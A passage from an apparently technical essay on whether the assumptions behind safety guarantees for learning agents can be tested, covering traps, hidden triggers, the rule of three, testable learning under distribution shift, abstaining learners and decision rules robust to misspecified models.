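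Kosoy accepted that low regret doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids the stove, but argued that a natural learning algorithm would touch it only if doing so was beneficial under some plausible hypothesis. She then proposed a stricter standard, under which the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added. She withdrew it in her next comment because two hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, without any policy being optimal for both. She tentatively suggested that an agent with a rich prior may have to touch the stove sometimes, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

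Her point about natural algorithms is plausible, but it concerns what such algorithms usually do, and the theorem guarantees only the regret bound. Matolcsi's objection also has limits. Detailed hypotheses are necessary when the world is much better than the worst case the agent knows about. If an engineer only needs a machine to do as well as that worst case, a few crude hypotheses may be enough.

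### Traps inside and outside the hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of traps. The two worlds in Heaven or Hell also count as infra-Bayesian hypotheses, so the same impossibility applies. Matolcsi reports a theorem of Kosoy's that agents can learn any class of hypotheses with finitely many states if they can get from each state to every other, whatever the environment does within the limits of the hypothesis. This condition is a stronger form of the recoverability assumption, because the agent must be able to get back even in the worst case.

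In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the sets M(a) are the same in every round. Suppose one action destroys a plant, after which every action earns 0 forever. A model can remain true after that only if it allows a reward of 0 for every action. Because the sets never change, it must allow this from the first round, so its lower bound on reward is never above 0. A model with a higher bound for any action becomes false once the agent destroys the plant. The guarantee therefore needs some other protection against traps, such as a mentor or a way to restore the plant.

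Even without a permanent trap, the agent may take risks that a cautious designer would reject. Kosoy's 2024 algorithm calculates the worst-case expected reward under each hypothesis, then follows the surviving hypothesis for which the best achievable value is highest. In the example of the plant with the hidden trigger, suppose one hypothesis is that running the plant causes harm with a probability of at most 1%, and another is that running it can have any result. Leaving the plant off for a day earns 0.95, as before, so the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 0.99 per day under the first hypothesis and 0.95 under the second. It therefore follows the first and runs the plant.

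After 100 harmless days, nothing has refuted the first hypothesis, so an agent that chooses in this way runs the plant on day 101, when the trigger appears. The second hypothesis was true all along, and acting on it would have kept the plant off. A standard test at the 5% level would reject the first hypothesis only after the fourth harmful day in a row. Regret of order √T allows about 100 units of loss over 10,000 days, ignoring constants, which is enough for about 105 harmful days. An agent that also took the worst case *across* its hypotheses would avoid this harm, but it would leave the plant off forever, since no data can refute the second hypothesis.

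### What the weaker assumption still demands

The assumption is still about the world's behaviour, which now has to lie inside at least one of the agent's sets. Designers can make this trivially true by including a set that allows every behaviour. In the bit feed, such a set guarantees 0.5 per bit, which the agent can get by passing every time. The assumption that matters is that some informative set contains the world's behaviour, and the designers must decide how much that set has to guarantee.

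Many plausible worlds satisfy the assumption that some partial hypothesis is true but violate ordinary realizability. A car's brakes and engine limit how it can move, even if nobody can model the driver. Designers can also make some partial hypotheses true, for example by fitting a device that keeps the car below 50 kilometres per hour, and they can test the device without knowing where the car will go. For tasks like this, the assumption is weaker than realizability and easier to check. But if a useful guarantee requires a hypothesis that covers almost everything the agent will meet, finding one takes much the same knowledge as building a complete model, and the assumption comes close to restating realizability.

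A single observation can refute a partial hypothesis. For example, one 1 in an even-numbered position refutes "every even-numbered bit is 0". But the first violation may itself be the harm, as with "this valve never sticks". A limit on probabilities is harder to refute, and the plant's record contains no warning sign before day 101.

The promise weakens gradually if designers allow for small errors in advance. Appel and Kosoy use this technique in a proof, replacing each model with a wider one that includes all nearby distributions. If each added distribution differs from one in the original set by at most 0.02 in the probability of any event, the worst-case reward falls by at most 0.02 per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds. The wider set covers a harm rate of 3% where the designers expected at most 1%. To cover the day of the trigger, when harm is certain, they would have to widen the set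 by 0.99, and the promised reward for running the plant would then be almost zero.

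## What data can and cannot show about an assumption before deployment

Until its trigger appears, the plant with the hidden trigger behaves exactly like a plant that never causes harm. Let P be the probabilities in the harmless world and Q those in the dangerous one. If the agent takes the same actions in both, then for every history h without the trigger,

P(h) / Q(h) = 1.

Any history without the trigger is equally probable in both worlds. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the worlds unchanged. If overseers start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the harmless world, they will have the same odds after a thousand years without the trigger.

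If the trigger never appears during the trial, even a better statistical test can't distinguish the dangerous plant from the harmless one. A test's result depends only on the record, and every record without the trigger is equally likely from either plant. A test that approves the harmless plant 95% of the time therefore also approves the dangerous one 95% of the time. If the trigger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing each day, it has a 9.5% chance of appearing in a 10,000-day trial, and the test still approves the dangerous plant at least 85% of the time.

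An agent's own choices can also keep it from distinguishing the true model from false ones. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that learns from the results of its actions and whose model class contains the true model. The agent's behaviour settles, but its final beliefs may include false models, as long as they match the true model's predictions for the action it keeps taking.

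People need a different kind of evidence to tell equivalent worlds apart. They can set off suspected triggers in a trial, but this requires some idea of what the triggers might be. They can also examine how the plant works, since an engineer may find something in its wiring diagram that no record of its behaviour contains.

### Claims that data can refute but not establish

Many assumptions in safety proofs are claims about every case, such as "performance never changes more steeply than L". Two accurate measurements can refute this claim, but no finite number of measurements can prove it. If engineers measure performance at 1,001 evenly spaced settings between 0 and 1, a spike one ten-thousandth wide can lie between two of them. One more setting, chosen at random, would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the spike.

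Recoverability is harder to test. Data can't establish it for states nobody has visited, and can't refute it either, because a trap looks the same as a state that takes a very long time to escape.

Realizability for the class of all programs has the same difficulty. This is the assumption that some program generates everything the agent will ever observe. A finite record cannot refute it, because some program lists any given finite record, and cannot establish it, because later observations might fit no program. The larger class that Cohen and Hutter use to defend realizability makes the assumption much more plausible than a class of two world-models would, but also much harder to refute.

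### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system goes through 1,000 trials without a failure, and each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A rate of 0.3% allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one trial per minute.

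The 95% describes the method, not the chance that this particular system is safe enough. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, about one system in twenty passes 1,000 trials by luck. A developer who tests 20 versions, each with this failure rate, has a 64% chance that at least one passes. The rule is misleading if the developer reports only that version's record.

The limit also applies only if the uses resemble the trials. Suppose the system works by day but always fails at night. If all 1,000 trials took place by day and 1% of real uses are at night, there will be no failures in the trials but 10,000 in a million uses.

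Testers can still limit the failure rate in use if they know how much the mix of cases can change. If no kind of case is more than C times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate can rise by a factor of at most C. If C is 100, a limit of 0.3% becomes 30%. If some kind of case occurs in use but never in testing, as with the night cases, no finite C is large enough.

### Algorithms that test their own assumptions

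Some learning algorithms depend on only part of what their assumptions say, so a test can focus on that part. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) applies this idea to learning from examples when an unknown fraction of the answers may be wrong. The goal is an agnostic guarantee over a class of rules.

One such class consists of halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that adds up weighted readings and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Fast methods for learning halfspaces assume that the readings follow a particular distribution, for instance a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan pair the learner with a tester, and the pair must meet two requirements:

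- If the readings satisfy the assumption, the tester probably accepts them.
- It is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner then fails to deliver its guarantee.

Nobody can test directly whether readings are Gaussian. Suppose someone secretly draws a billion points from a Gaussian and picks every example at random from that list. Strictly, the two distributions could hardly be more different, since the Gaussian gives the points on the list a total probability of zero. But the only clue in the data would be a repeated point, and the chance of a repeat among 1,000 examples is about 0.05%.

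The tester checks averages of low powers of the readings instead. For a standard Gaussian reading, the average is 0, the average square is 1 and the average fourth power is 3. A reading that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same first two averages, but its average fourth power is 1, so the tester can detect the difference. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if enough of these averages match, their learner works whether or not the readings are Gaussian. The secret list would pass the test, but the learner also works on that list.

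Testing the assumption sometimes takes too much computation to be practical. For monotone rules, in which changing an input from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "yes" to "no", the known learner takes time on the order of 2^√n for n inputs, ignoring the dependence on accuracy. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester and learner together need time on the order of 2^n. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants, the learner alone takes about 1,000 steps, while a tester and learner together need about 10³⁰.

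If some rule in the class is always right, the user has a simpler check, which is to test whether the learned rule is also almost always right on fresh examples. Without that assumption, the user can't tell whether an error rate of 10% on fresh examples is the best possible or far from it. Someone who only needs a low error rate can still measure it directly, within the limits of the rule of three.

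*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) recommends the approach for algorithms in general and calls those that use it "self-certifying". It reports rapid progress on testing assumptions about the input distribution, changes in that distribution, and label errors.

### Testing for changed inputs

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) extends the method to cases that differ from the training data. The learner gets labelled examples from training and unlabelled examples from the setting where the rule will be used. It must either reject or produce a rule with low error on the new cases. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept with high probability. The guarantee assumes nothing about how the new inputs are distributed.

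One of their methods looks for cases whose answer the training data don't determine. Suppose the correct rule is to stop the plant above some reading, and the training data show that the threshold lies between 70.0 and 70.2. Every rule that fits the data gives the same answers outside this gap. If 20 of 10,000 new readings fall inside it, any such rule is wrong on at most 0.2% of the new readings, and the learner can accept. If 3,000 fall inside, the error could be as high as 30%, so the learner should reject.

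This reasoning assumes that one threshold is correct for both old and new cases. Suppose a replacement sensor gives the same spread of readings, but readings between 60 and 70, which make up 10% of cases, now mean danger. The unlabelled readings look the same as before, so the learner accepts and is wrong on about 10% of the new cases.

Klivans and colleagues measure this problem with λ, the smallest total of old and new error that any single rule in the class achieves. In the example, λ is 10%, because a threshold of 70 is wrong on 10% of the new cases and a threshold of 60 is wrong on 10% of the old ones. They prove that when λ isn't zero, no learner of this kind can guarantee an error below the order of λ. The learner can't measure λ, because it doesn't have the new labels. The test replaces an assumption about inputs, but it doesn't check the assumption that some rule in the class is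 nearly right on both the old and new cases.

### Settings that allow only one run

An agent that acts in the world usually has no sample of its future situations, because those situations depend on what it does. Rejecting may not be safe either. A program that sorts scans can return one unlabelled, but an autopilot that rejects its assumptions still has to fly the aircraft or hand control to someone who can.

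Recent work on reinforcement learning certifies an agent's policies more often than its assumptions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policy certificates, which an agent recalculates in every episode. A certificate is a number U such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the current policy's value is at most U below the best policy's. Developers can wait to deploy the policy until U is small enough. Efficient methods exist for worlds with finitely many states and actions.

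If Heaven or Hell resets after each episode, an agent can try each action once and then know which is better. In a single run, it needs the certificate before its first choice. Any policy earns at most half the best policy's reward in one of the two worlds, so a certificate valid in both can't be below 1/2.

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) studies how to learn a certificate that a policy will reach its goal with probability 1. The learner can take a step in a simulator or reset it at any point, so irreversible mistakes are harmless during learning, but the certificate applies to the simulator. To apply it to the real world, developers must assume that the simulator matches the real world, but the real agent may meet a trigger that nobody put into the simulator.

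### Assumptions made true by design

People can sometimes make an assumption true instead of testing it. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan mention users who generate their own inputs from the required distribution and then ask for the correct labels. These users don't need a tester for the training data because they know how they produced the inputs.

Random sampling does the same for calibration, which means using known cases to set a margin of error. Suppose a hospital has a large archive of scans and a program that measures tumours. Staff draw 999 scans at random, compare the program's measurements with careful hand measurements, and record the tenth largest error. They then draw one more scan. Its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so the chance that it exceeds the recorded margin is at most 1%. This holds for any program and any kind of tumour, because it depends only on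 how the staff drew the scans.

The guarantee covers only the archive, since nobody can draw a random sample from next year's patients. If the hospital used the program only on archived cases, the assumption would be true of every case the program handled. To use it on new patients, the hospital must assume that they resemble the old ones.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses calibration examples in reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. Its procedure selects part of the dataset and either certifies that the selection meets a chosen safety target or returns it as uncertified. On tasks with no margin between the data and the target, it almost never issued a certificate, however many calibration examples it had. On one task with a small margin, even 3,200 examples weren't enough for a certificate in half the attempts.

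Users may be tempted to accept weaker evidence in such cases. The paper warns that the procedure would then have "the appearance of a test without its protection". It recommends choosing a less strict target instead, because the certificate for that target would still be valid.

Random checks can also support a claim about a single run in which conditions keep changing. Suppose an agent asks its mentor at random on 3% of its steps, and the mentor's answer always matches what the agent was going to do. If the mentor would have disagreed on 99 steps, the chance that the agent asked on none of them would be 0.97^99, or just under 5%. Overseers can therefore be 95% confident that there were fewer than 99 such steps, without modeling the world or assuming that one day resembles another.

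But this result describes the past, so if one of the undetected disagreements led to a trap, the harm has already happened. Backups and isolation, which also make assumptions true by design, can protect the agent from its first mistake if they are in place beforehand.

The engineers must also check that the design works as intended. For example, a fault in the random number generator could make the agent ask only in the mornings. They are still better placed than if they had to test a world-model, because they know what the generator should do and can examine it directly.

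### Learners that know what they know

No assumption about the outside world is certain to hold exactly, so it matters what happens when one is slightly false. Researchers have studied this for learners that can output "I don't know".

Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, reviews the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) model. In each round the learner either predicts an answer or abstains by saying "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only when it abstains. It must, with high probability, make no inaccurate predictions, and there must be a limit on how many times it abstains. If the class has N hypotheses and one is always right, the learner can predict when all the hypotheses not yet ruled out agree, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention rules out at least one false hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most N − 1 times.

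With a million hypotheses, this allows 999,999 abstentions, and some classes really do require that many. Balsubramani reports that tolerating k mistakes reduces the limit to

(k + 1) · N^(1/(k + 1)).

Allowing one mistake lowers it from 999,999 to 2,000, and allowing two lowers it to 300. This version of the learner sees the correct answer after every round. The reduction is useful where mistakes do little harm, but in a world with traps the one allowed mistake may be fatal.

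*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) finds a similar trade-off when inputs come from an unknown distribution and an adversary inserts misleading ones. For linear rules, one setting of its algorithm makes on the order of T^0.3 mistakes and T^0.9 unnecessary abstentions in T rounds. For a million rounds, that is about 63 mistakes and 250,000 unnecessary abstentions, ignoring constants and a factor that grows with the number of readings.

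Both results need a rule in the class that is always right. Balsubramani notes that demanding no inaccurate predictions makes no sense without this assumption, since all the hypotheses may agree on a wrong answer. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the assumption by allowing the best hypothesis to have some error. It shows that an efficient learner under this weaker assumption still leads to efficient reinforcement learning. But learning can be substantially slower than in the original model, even for simple problems.

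A learner can tolerate small errors in its models. Suppose it has a finite class of temperature models, one of which is never wrong by more than 1 degree. When the learner sees a true temperature, it drops only the models that missed it by more than 1 degree, so it always keeps the good model. It predicts the midpoint between the lowest and highest remaining forecasts if they are at most 2 degrees apart, and otherwise it abstains. When it predicts, the good model's forecast is within 1 degree of both the midpoint and the truth, so the prediction is wrong by at most 2 degrees. Each abstention eliminates at least one model, because no temperature can be within 1 degree of two forecasts that are more than 2 degrees apart.

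The error doubles but stays small, so the guarantee weakens gradually. But the designers have to know the 1-degree limit, and it must hold in every situation. If the good model is off by 50 degrees once a trigger appears, the learner can make a confident and disastrous prediction. Similarly, the guarantee in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) for a learner that can abstain requires the error of the class to be no larger than the accuracy the learner aims for.

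### How small errors grow when the data change

A learner may also choose a bad model even when its class contains one that is nearly right everywhere. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves this for least squares, the standard method of picking the model with the smallest average squared error.

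Suppose a class contains two models. The first is wrong by 0.01 in every situation, so its average squared error is 0.0001. The second is right except in one rare situation, which makes up 1 in 2,500 training cases, where it is wrong by slightly less than 0.5. Its average squared error is therefore just under 0.25/2,500, or 0.0001. With unlimited training data, least squares picks the second model. If the rare situation then becomes the usual one, that model's error is almost 0.5, about 50 times the first model's.

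In general, let ε be the largest error of the best model, and let C again limit how much more common any kind of case can become. Amortila and colleagues show that the squared error of least squares can reach almost

C · ε²

in use, even with infinite data. More data of the same kind can't remove this error.

They propose a method that compares two models only where their predictions differ by at least 3ε. In the example, the models differ that much only in the rare situation, where the first is much better, so the method chooses it. With enough data, this method's squared error is at most 17ε², whatever C is. For ε = 0.01, the typical error is at most about 0.04 instead of almost 0.5.

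When the data change, the amount of training data needed still grows in proportion to C. The method also doesn't appear computationally tractable, but its success proves that the amplification can be avoided when some model is nearly right everywhere.

Training data can't establish the assumption that a model is "nearly right everywhere". Developers can measure whether a model is nearly right *on average* over the training cases, but Amortila and colleagues show that this isn't enough for any learner that has to pick a model from its class. Their guarantee doesn't cover a trigger missing from the training data, because no finite C exists in that case.

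Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because a new policy changes which situations the agent meets. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that can find a near-optimal policy even when none of its models is true. The method requires some model to have low training error, which developers can check. It also requires data from a good exploration policy, and developers can't be sure they have that unless they know which situations matter. The proof therefore replaces realizability with a weaker assumption about the models and an additional assumption that the data cover the situations that matter.

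False models sometimes do no harm. Suppose machine A pays 10 and machine B pays 2, but in all of the agent's models, A pays exactly three times as much as B. All of these models are false, but every one that predicts positive payments ranks A first, so the agent chooses correctly. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) works out which reward values allow an agent to learn good behaviour from false models, including cases where the model error is large. Designers need to know something about the true rewards to know in advance that a problem is one of these cases.

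### Acting on the possibility that every model is false

Lanzani's decision-maker treats misspecification as a possibility and hedges against it, without needing a proof that its models are right. It has a set of models and updates their weights with Bayes' rule. To evaluate an action under a model q, it imagines an opponent who can replace q's probabilities with others, p, and computes

min over p of { E_p[utility] + R(p‖q) / λ }.

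R is the relative entropy, which measures how far p departs from q, and λ measures the agent's concern. When λ is large, the opponent's penalty for departures is small, so the agent considers worse cases. The agent then averages the results over its models.

In the plant example, leaving the plant off for a day earns 0.95, and running it has an expected reward of 0.99 under the model with a 1% chance of harm. With λ = 1, the value of running falls to about 0.98, so the agent runs the plant. With λ = 3, the opponent raises the chance of harm to about 17%, and the value falls to 0.94, even after adding back the penalty for departing from the model. The agent then leaves the plant off, although running it has the higher expected reward under the agent's only model.

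The pessimistic agent of 2020 takes its worst case over models it already has, whereas this agent also considers probabilities that none of its models contains. But R is infinite when p allows an outcome that q rules out, so if a model gives harm a probability of exactly zero, the opponent can't introduce harm, however large λ is.

Lanzani lets λ depend on the record, so that the concern shrinks as the models explain the past better. One way to adjust λ is based on a standard statistical comparison of the models with less restricted ones. He shows that in the long run, an agent that does this earns at least what it could guarantee in the worst case, even if all its models are false, and has no regret if one of them is true. An agent that fully trusts its models lacks the first property, and one with a fixed level of concern can't have both.

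This rule does not protect against the hidden trigger. The 1% model fits a hundred harmless days well, so the concern stays low until day 101. Lanzani also assumes that outcome probabilities depend only on the current action and never change, which excludes triggers and traps.

The rule can work well when mistakes are reversible. Lanzani gives the example of a central bank with simplified models of the economy. A cautious policy produces results that fit the models, so the bank becomes less concerned that they are wrong and adopts a more aggressive policy. If later results don't fit, its concern rises and it becomes cautious again. The bank doesn't have to establish beforehand that its models are true, but it must be able to return to the cautious policy.
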